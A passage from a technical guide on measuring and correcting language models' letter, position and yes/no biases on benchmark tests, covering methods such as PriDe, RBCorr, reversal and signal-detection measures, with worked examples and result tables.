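| Largest possible accuracy gap between two versions of the test | 40 points | 15 points |

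X and Y have the same bias score, but X changes its answer on 40% of items and favours A only slightly when it does, while Y rarely changes its answer and nearly always chooses A when it does. The last row follows from the flip rate alone, because an item that doesn't flip is answered correctly in every version or in none.

The spread and the flip rate can also disagree for real models. Ok and colleagues compared base models with their further-trained releases on the same benchmark. In about one pair in six, the two measures moved in opposite directions, even when only changes too large to be explained by the sample of items were counted. The further-trained model usually flipped less, but its remaining flips were sometimes so lopsided that the spread rose.

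The flip rate and the skew are also related to different properties of a model. Across models and benchmarks, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, while the skew had a correlation of only −0.33. The skew instead follows the option prior. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's prior on a separate 5% of the items and found that answers on flipping items leaned towards the letters this prior favoured.

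### Estimating the prior and dividing it out

The usual prior corrections all finish by dividing each letter's probability by the model's prior for that letter, as in the first section. Subtracting the log of the prior from the log-probability does the same thing. In the invented item below, the correction changes the answer from A to B.

| Letter | Observed probability | Prior | Observed ÷ prior | Rescaled to sum to 1 |
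|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.46** | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.25 | **1.36** | **0.37** |
| C | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The model made A 1.35 times as probable as B. Its prior favours A over B by a factor of 1.6, so A's lead is smaller than the prior alone would produce, and the correction puts B ahead of A. If A had led by more than a factor of 1.6, the correction would not have changed the answer. The correction therefore changes few answers when a model is confident on most items.

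The methods differ in where the prior comes from. *Contextual calibration* (2021) gets it from an empty question. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) replaced the question with "N/A", a mask placeholder or nothing, kept the instructions and worked examples, and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each answer. This takes only a few extra runs per prompt, but it relies on the model treating an empty question much as it treats a real one.

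*PriDe*, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses real items and rotations. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior for that letter multiplied by its probability for the content of the option next to it. Over a full rotation, each letter appears next to every option once. If the tester multiplies each letter's probabilities across the rotation, the option contents contribute the same factor to every letter's product, so the products differ only because of the priors.

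A two-option item can illustrate this. Suppose the model's prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and its belief is 0.55 for "Ascorbic acid" and 0.45 for "Iron". With "Ascorbic acid" at A, the products are 0.33 and 0.18, which rescale to 0.647 and 0.353. With "Iron" at A, they are 0.27 and 0.22, which rescale to 0.551 and 0.449. The model answers A both times, so the item flips from "Ascorbic acid" to "Iron". The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.597 for A and 0.398 for B, and rescaling these means recovers the prior. Dividing the second version's probabilities by this prior yields 0.92 for A and 1.12 for B, which changes the answer to "Ascorbic acid". The same correction leaves the first version's answer at "Ascorbic acid".

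PriDe estimates the model's prior without the answer key, using a sample of items that is often 5% of the test. The tester averages the priors from those items and divides the model's option probabilities on the remaining items by that average. With four options and a 5% sample, the three extra versions of each sampled item increase the number of prompts by 15%.

*Batch calibration* averages each letter's log-probability over a batch of ordinary test items, without rotations, then subtracts the averages and refines them as more batches come in. It needs no extra runs or answer key, but it can correct for knowledge as if it were bias. If A is correct for 40% of the items in the batch, a good model should give A a high average, and subtracting that average makes the model less likely to choose A even when A is correct. In their own tests, Ok and colleagues averaged over all rotations of the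 sampled items, which prevents this.

Bhatt and Ivanova's method, *RBCorr*, deals with the problem by using calibration items drawn so that each answer is correct equally often. It averages the log-probability of each answer over that set, then subtracts these averages from the answers' log-probabilities on all the other items. They tried sets of 20 to 1,000 items, with 100 random draws for each size, and found little further gain beyond 100 items. The method adds no model runs, but it requires the answer key for the calibration items, which anyone marking the test already has.

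### Combining an ordering with its reversal

A tester can ask each question twice and combine the answers instead of estimating a prior. Ok and colleagues take a method from work by Wei and others in 2024 in which the second version lists the options in reverse order. The tester multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. The probabilities in the table are all invented, and 0.40 and 0.37 are those of the small model in the first section.

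| Option | Original order | Reversed order | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiamine | A: **0.40** | D: 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Iron | B: 0.05 | C: 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Ascorbic acid | C: 0.37 | B: **0.45** | **0.167** |
| Vitamin D | D: 0.18 | A: 0.30 | 0.054 |

Reversing the order of the options swaps A with D and B with C. Across the two versions, an option that starts at A or D gets the model's preferences for both of those letters, and an option that starts at B or C gets its preferences for B and C. If the preference declines by equal steps from A to D, the two sums are equal and the bias cancels exactly. A preference for the outer letters over the inner ones doesn't cancel at all, and a preference for A alone cancels only in part. Real preferences mix these patterns, and on four-option tests the part that remained after reversal had, on average, about half the standard deviation of the full preference.

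### What each method changes

Ok and colleagues compared these methods on the ten of their benchmarks that have at least three options, because reversing two options is the same as rotating them. They estimated each prior on 5% of the items and scored every method on the rest. Placing all the correct answers under one letter rather than another changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average (see the first section).

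| Method | Accuracy range across correct-answer letters | Pairs of models whose order changes between rotations | Change in accuracy | Change in share of items with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Batch calibration (variant) | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
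| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

A prior correction and a reversal do about equally well in the first column of results, but they affect flips differently. PriDe stopped 3.5% of items from flipping and made another 2.7% start, so it reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. The reversal stopped 15.9% from flipping and made 0.9% start. This difference explains the column on rankings, because the order of two models can change between rotations only if some of their answers change from right to wrong or back. PriDe alone therefore does not help a tester who wants to know which of two models is better.

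In the last column, the share of items on which a model sticks to one wrong option rose by more than accuracy did with the reversal. In nine out of ten of these cases, that option was already the model's most frequent choice across the versions, and in about two in five, the model had previously been wrong in every rotation, but with different options. The rise is therefore less damaging than it sounds, because much of what disappears is credit for being right in one order by luck. Stability still can't stand in for correctness, since a method can make a model's answers look more stable while many of them settle on the wrong option.

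PriDe works well on the kind of bias it assumes, a letter preference that is the same on every item. When Ok and colleagues added artificial preferences of this kind, with known shapes, to the models' MMLU scores, PriDe largely removed each of them. The prior it estimates also captures something about the model, since dividing by it raised accuracy by 0.5 points, while dividing by the same prior with its letters scrambled lowered accuracy by 0.6. PriDe still leaves many flips, which could come from preferences that vary from item to item or from errors in the estimate, and the study doesn't separate these two causes.

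PriDe followed by the reversal takes a little over twice as much compute as a single run and narrows the range to about a third of its original size. Averaging the model's probabilities for each option over all four rotations takes nearly twice as much compute as that, but it requires no estimate of the prior. Zheng and colleagues treat it as the strong baseline that methods using less compute should approach.

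### When a correction helps and when it does harm

Bhatt and Ivanova tested the RBCorr correction on 12 open-weight models: a small and a larger one from each of the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, in base and instruction-tuned versions. They used four sets of yes-no questions, two sets of three-way questions on whether one sentence follows from another, and MMLU split into four domains. The models were moderately biased towards "No" on the yes-no questions and strongly biased towards the label "1" on the three-way ones, but they chose the four letters fairly evenly on MMLU. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased, and the correction helped the smaller Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 models most.

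The comparison with other methods covers only the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. The table gives results for the base version, with two worked examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy before correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARITH (yes-no, sums) | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| bAbI (yes-no, reading) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
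| COMPS (yes-no, properties of things) | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 |
| EWoK (yes-no, everyday knowledge) | 65.9% | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| SNLI (three-way) | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MultiNLI (three-way) | 49.2% | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU humanities | 52.5% | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU social science | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU STEM | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU other | 68.3% | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

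The bias figure explains the gain of almost 29 points on bAbI. Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias as half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of answers the model gave and an even split. For this model on bAbI, the bias was 0.41, so the model gave one of the two answers 91% of the time. Since each answer was correct for half of the questions, such a model can score at most 50% plus 9%, or 59%. It scored 59.0%, so it was right whenever it gave its less favoured answer. It could tell the two kinds of question apart very well but set the threshold between them in the wrong place. RBCorr reduced the bias to 0.009.

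On MMLU there was little bias to remove, and batch calibration and RBCorr changed accuracy by less than a point. Contextual calibration did serious harm, raising the letter bias in social science from 0.04 to 0.39. The empty question it used followed two worked examples whose answers were C and B, and with no options to consider, the model may have responded to that pattern rather than showing the preference it has on real items. Whatever the cause, testers should check the distribution of letters both before and after a correction. The instruction-tuned version was less sensitive throughout, with changes between −1.7 and +5.8 points for all three methods.

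Bhatt and Ivanova also compared RBCorr with PriDe, using the published PriDe results for four Llama 2 models on MMLU. The two methods did about equally well on three of the models. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, PriDe raised accuracy by 9.6% of its original value and RBCorr by 2.5%. This is too little evidence to choose between them, and the choice will more often depend on whether the tester can do extra runs or has an answer key for the calibration items.

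A correction estimated in one setting rarely worked in another. Bhatt and Ivanova applied RBCorr's correction terms to a different dataset, model or prompt, changing only one of these at a time and keeping the question type and model family the same. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction achieved by a correction estimated in the new setting.

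| What changed | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 200 of 912 (22%) |
| Model | 105 of 1,008 (10%) |
| Prompt | 65 of 624 (10%) |

The criterion is strict, and failing to reach 80% of the gain from a target's own correction means little when that gain is almost nothing. Even so, averaged over all pairs, correction terms borrowed from another model or another prompt barely changed accuracy and made the bias slightly worse. Terms from another dataset raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Zheng and colleagues are more optimistic about moving a prior between subject areas, because they found that llama-30B favoured A and B on several benchmarks. But they also found that the same model avoided C without worked examples and favoured it with five. Estimating the prior anew for each model, prompt and dataset takes only about 100 items, so there is little need to settle whether priors transfer.

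### What the corrections take for granted

All of these methods need the probabilities of the answer letters, so they apply to letter scoring and not to answers the model writes after reasoning. Batch calibration and RBCorr also need the correct answers in the calibration sample to be spread evenly over the letters. Otherwise, their averages will reflect the model's knowledge as well as its bias. PriDe doesn't need this because it pairs every option with every letter. If the model's preferred letter is correct more often than the others in a test, a correction will rightly lower the score.

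The most doubtful assumption is that one prior fits all the questions. It is false if a model leans towards A on long questions and D on short ones, or if it favours the last option only on questions it can't answer correctly. Ok and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption is partly false for most models, since removing the average prior leaves nearly as many flips as before. And because the prior covers only letters, it can't correct a preference for an option's content.

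### Popular options

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, by Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), examines one such preference. They took 12,210 factual questions, had GPT-4o propose 20 wrong answers to each, and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They then built several four-option versions of each question, with the same correct answer but different wrong answers, and tested 22 open-weight models on them. The table shows four models' accuracy on the 874 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts.

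| Model | Random distractors | One very popular, two moderately popular | Three most popular | All less popular than the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 40.3% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 34.8% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 26.1% | 33.6% | 31.0% |

Including one very popular distractor among less popular ones lowered these models' scores by 3 to 6 points. Using three very popular distractors did not lower scores, and Gemma-2-9B did better with them than with random distractors. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous names with no connection to the question are easy to rule out. The last column is hard to interpret because they used random distractors when a question lacked enough obscure ones, and half of the correct answers in MuSiQue were themselves quite obscure.

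Their headline figures are much more dramatic but deserve less weight, because they come from a version with the three most popular distractors, all of which are more popular than the correct answer. In that version, they report a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a popular option. They also find that 99.8% of errors, on questions the models could answer without options, went to an option more popular than the correct answer, but any error in this version has to. The design also makes their correction look better than it is, because always picking the least popular option would score 100% without any knowledge. The correction lowers the scores of popular options and raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points for four models.

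The figures for commercial models also contain an inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is reported to have chosen the right answer 58.7% of the time and one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time. The right answer is always the least popular of the four options on these questions, so the two shares can't overlap, yet they add up to 109.2%.

Abdallah and colleagues also looked at 1,529 cases in which one of five models had already answered correctly without seeing any options. When the options included the three most popular distractors, the models picked the right one in only 52% of these cases. Abdallah and colleagues don't report the figure for random distractors on the same items, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the distractors' popularity and how much from having a list to choose from.

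The size of the effect is uncertain, but reordering can't remove it, because a distractor is equally famous in every position. If a model picks it in every rotation, the item doesn't flip, adds equally to every letter and doesn't affect either factor of the bias score. As expected of a method that corrects for letters, PriDe changed accuracy on the items with popular distractors by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. The remedy is to use distractors that are about as well known as the correct answers, which testers can check with the same page-view counts that Abdallah and colleagues used.

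### Closed models

When the developer withholds log-probabilities, the tester can still count written answers. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this for closed and reasoning models on a multiple-response test, computing RStd from the options the models listed. RStd ranged from 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 to 18.8 for Claude 3.7 with reasoning, while Claude 3.7 without reasoning had 6.6. Some items have 15 options, so there are few items for the later letters and the estimates are noisy. Changing the labels did not reduce RStd, which averaged 7.4 across three models with the usual labels, 10.2 with numbers and 11.6 with lower-case letters.

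Rotations work with written answers too, but a closed model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and such a change looks the same as a flip caused by rotation. Ok and colleagues ran three recent OpenAI models on the four rotations of 535 MMLU items, and ran the first rotation twice.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answers that differ when the same version is repeated | Answers that differ between two versions |
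|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For gpt-6-luna, two calls on different versions of a question disagreed only about 4 points more often than two calls on the same version. Its flip rate of 34% overstates the effect of option order, because half as many answers changed even when the prompt stayed the same. The other two models showed no clear difference, and a conservative test did not detect uneven use of the letters in any of the three. On this evidence, letter bias is a smaller problem in current commercial models than in the open-weight models of the main study, and inconsistency between repeated calls is a larger problem than letter bias, at least for gpt-6-luna. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the figures may not apply to answers that follow long reasoning.

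A tester who sees only the model's text should therefore run every item in all K rotations, repeat at least one rotation, and report the average accuracy along with how often answers differ between rotations and between repeats of the same rotation. The K answers to one item are not independent, so the tester must compute the standard error from the item averages. A majority vote over the rotations leaves only one answer per item, so the flip rate should be calculated from the answers before the vote. Bhatt and Ivanova mention estimating the missing probabilities by sampling many replies at a high temperature, but expect this to be less precise.

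If the budget allows only one run, the tester can still balance the answer key by shuffling the options. Shuffling doesn't recover the items the model gets wrong because of its preference, and a single run can't show how many there are.

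## Correcting the prior on "yes" and "no"

Many capability tests ask yes-or-no questions. The tester asks a model whether a claim is true, whether an answer it gave earlier is right, or whether a text or program has some property, such as a security flaw. These items are easy to write and mark, and people use models for the same kinds of checking. However, testers can't correct a bias toward "yes" by rotating the options. In a lettered question they can move "Ascorbic acid" from C to A, but "yes" always means that the claim is true unless they rewrite the question. If a model merely favours the word "yes", that preference looks like a judgement that the claims are true.

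### Evidence plus a constant

With access to log-probabilities, a tester can compute the *log-odds* of "yes", which are positive when "yes" is the more probable answer:

log P("yes" | x) − log P("no" | x) = e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the evidence the model gets from item x, and b is the option prior for "yes" over "no", which is the same for every item. Prior correction therefore means subtracting an estimate of b.

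Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) studied this constant in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* before they developed RBCorr. In an example from the study's poster, Sally pays Harry's salary and the question is whether Sally is Harry's boss. The log-probabilities were −4.675 for "yes" and −5.179 for "no", so the log-odds were 0.50 and the model correctly answered "yes". If b were 0.8 for this model, subtracting it would leave evidence of −0.30 and change the answer to "no", which is wrong. Because a correction can introduce errors like this one, it improves a score only if it fixes more answers than it breaks.

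There are three common ways to estimate b.

| Estimate | Calculation | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-input baseline | The log-odds with no question in the prompt | A real question leaves the preference unchanged |
| Dataset mean | The average log-odds over a sample of items | "Yes" is correct for half of the sample |
| Class-balanced mean | The average for items whose answer is "yes" and the average for items whose answer is "no", added and halved | The evidence is equally strong on both kinds of item |

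Only the class-balanced mean, which Bhatt and Ivanova use in RBCorr, needs an answer key. It avoids the error described in the previous section, in which knowledge is counted as bias because the sample is unbalanced. Suppose that b is 1 and the evidence averages +0.75 on true statements and −0.75 on false ones. If 80% of the sample is true, the evidence averages 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the mean of the log-odds is 1.45. Subtracting 1.45 replaces the lean towards "yes" with a lean of 0.45 towards "no". The error grows with the model's knowledge, because a model that separates true from false more widely has a higher average on a mostly true sample.

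### Hits and false alarms

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the tendency to give one answer. The *hit rate* H is the share of true statements to which the model says "yes", and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of false statements to which it says "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

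d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The *sensitivity* d' is the distance between the average evidence for true and for false statements, in standard deviations. The *criterion* c is the level of evidence above which the model answers "yes", measured from the midpoint between the two averages. If c is negative, the model leans towards "yes". In these units, c equals −b.

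On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, the accuracy of a hypothetical model with a d' of 1.5 depends heavily on its criterion. That d' is realistic because Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured values between 1.4 and 1.8 for two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that judged whether statements about assorted facts were true.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
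|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0, no lean | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| c = −1, lean towards "yes" | 96% | 60% | 68% |
| c = +0.45, after subtracting the mean of a sample that is 80% true | 62% | 12% | 75% |

The lean lowers accuracy by nine points, although the model discriminates equally well in all three rows. The faulty correction recovers most of that loss here. But for a stronger model with a d' of 4 and no lean, subtracting the mean of the same kind of sample would lower accuracy from 98% to 89%.

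If the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of the test items, a lean toward "yes" raises the score. The leaning model gets 85%, the model without a lean gets 77%, and a model that always says "yes" gets 80%. Accuracy on a yes-no test therefore means little unless we know the share of items whose answer is "yes".

The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for true and false statements. They also fail if H or F is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of true statements and to the number of false statements. This keeps the result finite, but d' is still a poor estimate for a model that says "yes" to nearly everything, because it depends on only a few answers.

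### Comparing a true statement with a false one

Showing the model a true and a false statement side by side and asking which is true also deals with the lean. A constant preference for calling statements true applies to both, so it cancels out. The evidence for the two statements differs by d' on average, and if the two vary independently, the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The model is therefore right with probability Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. For a d' of 1.5, that is 86%.

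This model has now scored 68%, 77% and 86% with the same underlying capability. Chance is 50% in each case, so correcting for it still leaves different scores of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.71. Adding distractors lowers accuracy again. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) converts accuracy on four-option questions into d' using a formula for choosing the strongest of several candidates, under which a d' of 1.5 corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%. The formula assumes that the options are independent, but carefully matched distractors are not.

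Presenting two statements together reintroduces the position bias described in the previous section. If the invented model favours the first statement by 1 unit, it is right 96% of the time when the true statement comes first and 64% of the time when it comes second, an average of 80%. Running each pair in both orders and adding up the log-odds for each statement cancels a constant preference for a position. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) ran its pairs in both orders because of this risk.

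The same paper also has a way to compare two sentences without putting them in one prompt. It asks a yes-no question about each sentence separately and counts the pair as correct if

log P("yes" | good) + log P("no" | bad) > log P("yes" | bad) + log P("no" | good)

Rearranging the terms shows that this holds exactly when the log-odds of "yes" are higher for the good sentence than for the bad one. The constant b appears on both sides and cancels, and position bias can't arise because there are no first and second options. If the two sentences are closely matched, biases that affect both, such as a tendency to say "yes" about familiar topics, also cancel. The tester needs log-probabilities and a wrong partner for every right sentence.

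### A measure without a cut-off

When the items don't come in pairs, the tester can compare every true statement with every false one. The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, is the share of these comparisons in which the true statement has the higher log-odds. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three true statements have log-odds of "yes" of 3.1, 1.9 and 0.8, and three false ones have 2.2, 0.6 and 0.4. All six are positive, so the model answers "yes" every time and scores 50%. But the true statement has the higher log-odds in seven of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Adding a constant to all six numbers would not change the AUC. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the AUC equals the accuracy on unmatched pairs, and d' = √2 × z(AUC), so a d' of 1.5 corresponds to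 an AUC of 0.86.

Laubrock's experiments show that accuracy can greatly understate a model's sensitivity when the model favors one answer. He asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI, and used the log-odds of the two answers as the evidence. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. One base model, OLMo 2, called 89% of a set of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order and none of them with the order reversed. Laubrock could still measure sensitivity from the log-odds, averaged over both orders.

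Some results were below chance. Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper articles after post-training, meaning human texts tended to get higher log-odds of "AI" than AI texts did. A lean can't cause this and subtracting a constant can't fix it, because both shift all the log-odds together. A tester who finds an AUC clearly below 0.5 should look for a misread question, a reversed answer key or a misleading cue that the model relies on.

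### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with survey statements, and models trained on human text might do the same. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this on 16 open-weight models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families, two base and two instruction-tuned from each. They converted two existing datasets into yes-no questions, with "yes" correct for half and "no" for the other half. COMPS supplied 2,100 questions about properties, such as whether an iguana (or a trolley) basks in the sun, and EWoK supplied 2,056 about short everyday situations. They measured the lean toward either answer as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions, so it runs from −1 (all "no") to +1 (all "yes").

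Whether the models leaned towards "yes" or "no" varied by model family, dataset and prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "yes" on COMPS, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no" on EWoK. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reduced the lean in every family except MPT, which switched from "yes" to "no" on COMPS. Instruction-tuned models leaned less than their base versions, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average.

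The 2025 study also compared two corrections, a zero-input baseline and a dataset mean. For the dataset mean, Bhatt and Ivanova used 80% of the questions to correct the other 20%, repeating this until every question was corrected. In the table, −100% means the average lean disappeared, and −200% means it became equally strong in the opposite direction. The changes in accuracy are relative to the original accuracy, not in percentage points.

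| Prompt and dataset | Zero-input: lean | Zero-input: accuracy | Dataset mean: lean | Dataset mean: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, COMPS | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Question only, EWoK | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| Two examples, COMPS | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| Two examples, EWoK | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The zero-input baseline was unreliable, which is unsurprising because the lean changed with the dataset and the prompt, and the baseline contains neither. Using the dataset mean worked well, but the data were balanced, which is the best case for that method. The poster correctly subtracts the means, but the paper describes the last step with the sign reversed, so implementing it as written would double the lean. The modest gains in the table are more typical than RBCorr's 29-point gain on bAbI.

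Models can still lean strongly toward "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Most models favoured one answer, but which one varied by model. The paper scores each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" or on those whose correct answer is "no", whichever is lower. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance on this measure.

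That measure exposes a lean well, because a model that always says "yes" scores zero. But it doesn't show that the other 20 models can't follow the inferences. The invented model with a criterion of −1 has a d' of 1.5, yet it would fail the test because it would get only 40% of false statements right. Finding out how many of the 20 can tell valid from invalid inferences would require their d' or AUC.

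### The word, its position and the verdict

A model that seems to prefer "yes" may instead prefer the option printed first, as in "Answer yes or no", or tend to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these causes by varying them independently. The paper uses moral dilemmas, which have no answer key, so its results don't measure capability, but the same method can be applied to factual tests.

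It begins by asking each question in two opposite ways. In a factual test, these could be "Is this statement true?" and "Is this statement false?". Let p₁ be the probability that the model accepts the statement when "yes" means accepting it, and p₂ the probability when "no" means accepting it. Then

judgement = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull = p₁ − p₂

If p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.50, the judgement is 0.30 in favour of the statement and the pull towards "yes" is also 0.30.

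If the prompt always prints "yes" first, this pull combines the effects of the word and its position. Huang therefore repeats both questions with "no" printed first. The average of the two pulls is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of the position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the pull with "yes" first was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the second option.

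A further step is to replace "yes" and "no" with A and B and vary which letter stands for which verdict. Any remaining preference is then for the affirmative verdict itself. For GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, the ordinary pull was only −0.08, but the preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42, which balancing words and positions would not have revealed.

On a factual test, the version with letters takes eight prompts per item, because it combines two wordings, two orders and two meanings for each letter. It works only if the model understands that the two wordings are opposites, which can't be assumed. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between ways of negating the same question, such as "incorrect" and "not correct". The items also have to be hard enough. Huang found that the pull nearly vanished on dilemmas where the model's judgement was firm, so a small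 average pull on easy questions is weak evidence of no bias.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) shows why this separation is needed. It tested five models on questions about legal texts, using a neutral version, such as whether a clause was valid or void, and a yes/no version, such as "Is this clause valid?". In English, all five models answered "no" to the yes/no version 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. "No" was also common when the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means.

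The counts don't support that conclusion well. In the question about disagreeing, "no" means that the clause is valid, so it should be compared with "valid" in the neutral question. All five models chose "no" less often than they had chosen "valid"; for GPT-4o, the counts were 1,476 and 2,129. These figures fit a shift towards judging clauses invalid better than a shift towards a particular word. Part of that shift may come from the neutral question, which always named "valid" first. In German and Polish, Braun found no consistent pattern.

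### Models judging their own answers

Testers also use two-way questions to find out whether a model can recognise its own mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues had their models answer a question, then showed them the question with the proposed answer and asked whether it was "(A) True" or "(B) False". *P(True)* is the probability the model assigns to the first option. They first tried this on ordinary multiple-choice items, balancing the set by using the correct answer and one random wrong answer for each question. Their largest model was well calibrated on this set, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1.

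Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on the AUC, which measures how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. On tasks with short answers, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also improved the results considerably.

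Prior correction needs particular care here because the share of true items is the model's own accuracy. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, the sample is unbalanced and the dataset mean is a biased estimate of the prior. "True" is also always option A in this prompt, so a preference for the letter A would count as confidence. Swapping the labels on half of the items removes that problem.

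Comparing models is also difficult, because each model judges a different set of answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort the answers of smaller models more easily. A stronger model may therefore get a lower AUC simply because its mistakes are more plausible. To compare two models as judges, the tester should give both the same answers to judge.

### Does a corrected score describe a model that anyone uses?

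One objection to all of these corrections is that users receive the uncorrected answers. A corrected accuracy of 77% does not help them if the model approves 60% of false claims. This objection is right when the goal is to predict how a fixed product will behave with a fixed prompt, and the tester should then report the uncorrected hit rate and false-alarm rate.

It has less force when the goal is to measure what a model can do. Laubrock changed only the sentence that told the models what share of the texts was AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d' by only 0.14. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same contrast for system prompts, across 13 models and eight families of prompts. The lean toward one answer thus depends on both the model and its prompt, and an uncorrected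 score applies to one combination of the two, which another user may never encounter.

The evidence only partly supports a common argument for correction, which is that prompting or tuning can easily remove a constant lean, so the corrected score shows what a user could get with little effort. In Bhatt and Ivanova's study, worked examples and instruction tuning usually reduced the lean, but the MPT models show that examples can also reverse it. Prompts easily move the criterion, but by unpredictable amounts. Changing the stated share from 20% to 80% would move an ideal judge's log-odds by 2.77. The same change moved the log-odds of Laubrock's base models by 0.18 to 1.40, and those of five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93.

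Fine-tuning can change more than a model's bias toward "yes" or "no". When Laubrock fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, its judgements improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. A gain after tuning therefore doesn't prove that the model could already make the distinction and was only biased toward the wrong answer.

A tester can reliably remove a constant lean towards "yes" or "no" by measuring it on a small labelled set, as RBCorr does, and moving the cut-off. Someone without log-probabilities can instead show the model two candidates in both orders and keep the one it selects. A motivated user could easily do either, so for most capability tests the corrected accuracy or the AUC is the better estimate of what the model can do. The tester should estimate the correction on separate items and publish it alongside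 the uncorrected hit and false-alarm rates. The discussion of thresholds covers how far a corrected score can justify a decision about safeguards.

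## What showing the options does to the score

The corrections described so far remove a model's preference for a letter, a position or a word, but the model still sees the four options and can use them to find the right answer. On the scurvy item, the options could help in six ways.

| How the list helps | On the scurvy item |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | The model has no idea and hits C one time in four |
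| Recognition in place of recall | It can't produce the name, but "Ascorbic acid" looks right once it appears |
| Elimination | It knows that a lack of the other three causes beriberi, anaemia and rickets, so C is left over |
| Working backwards | It asks what a lack of each option would cause and finds scurvy under C |
| Repair of a near miss | It comes up with "citric acid" and picks the closest option |
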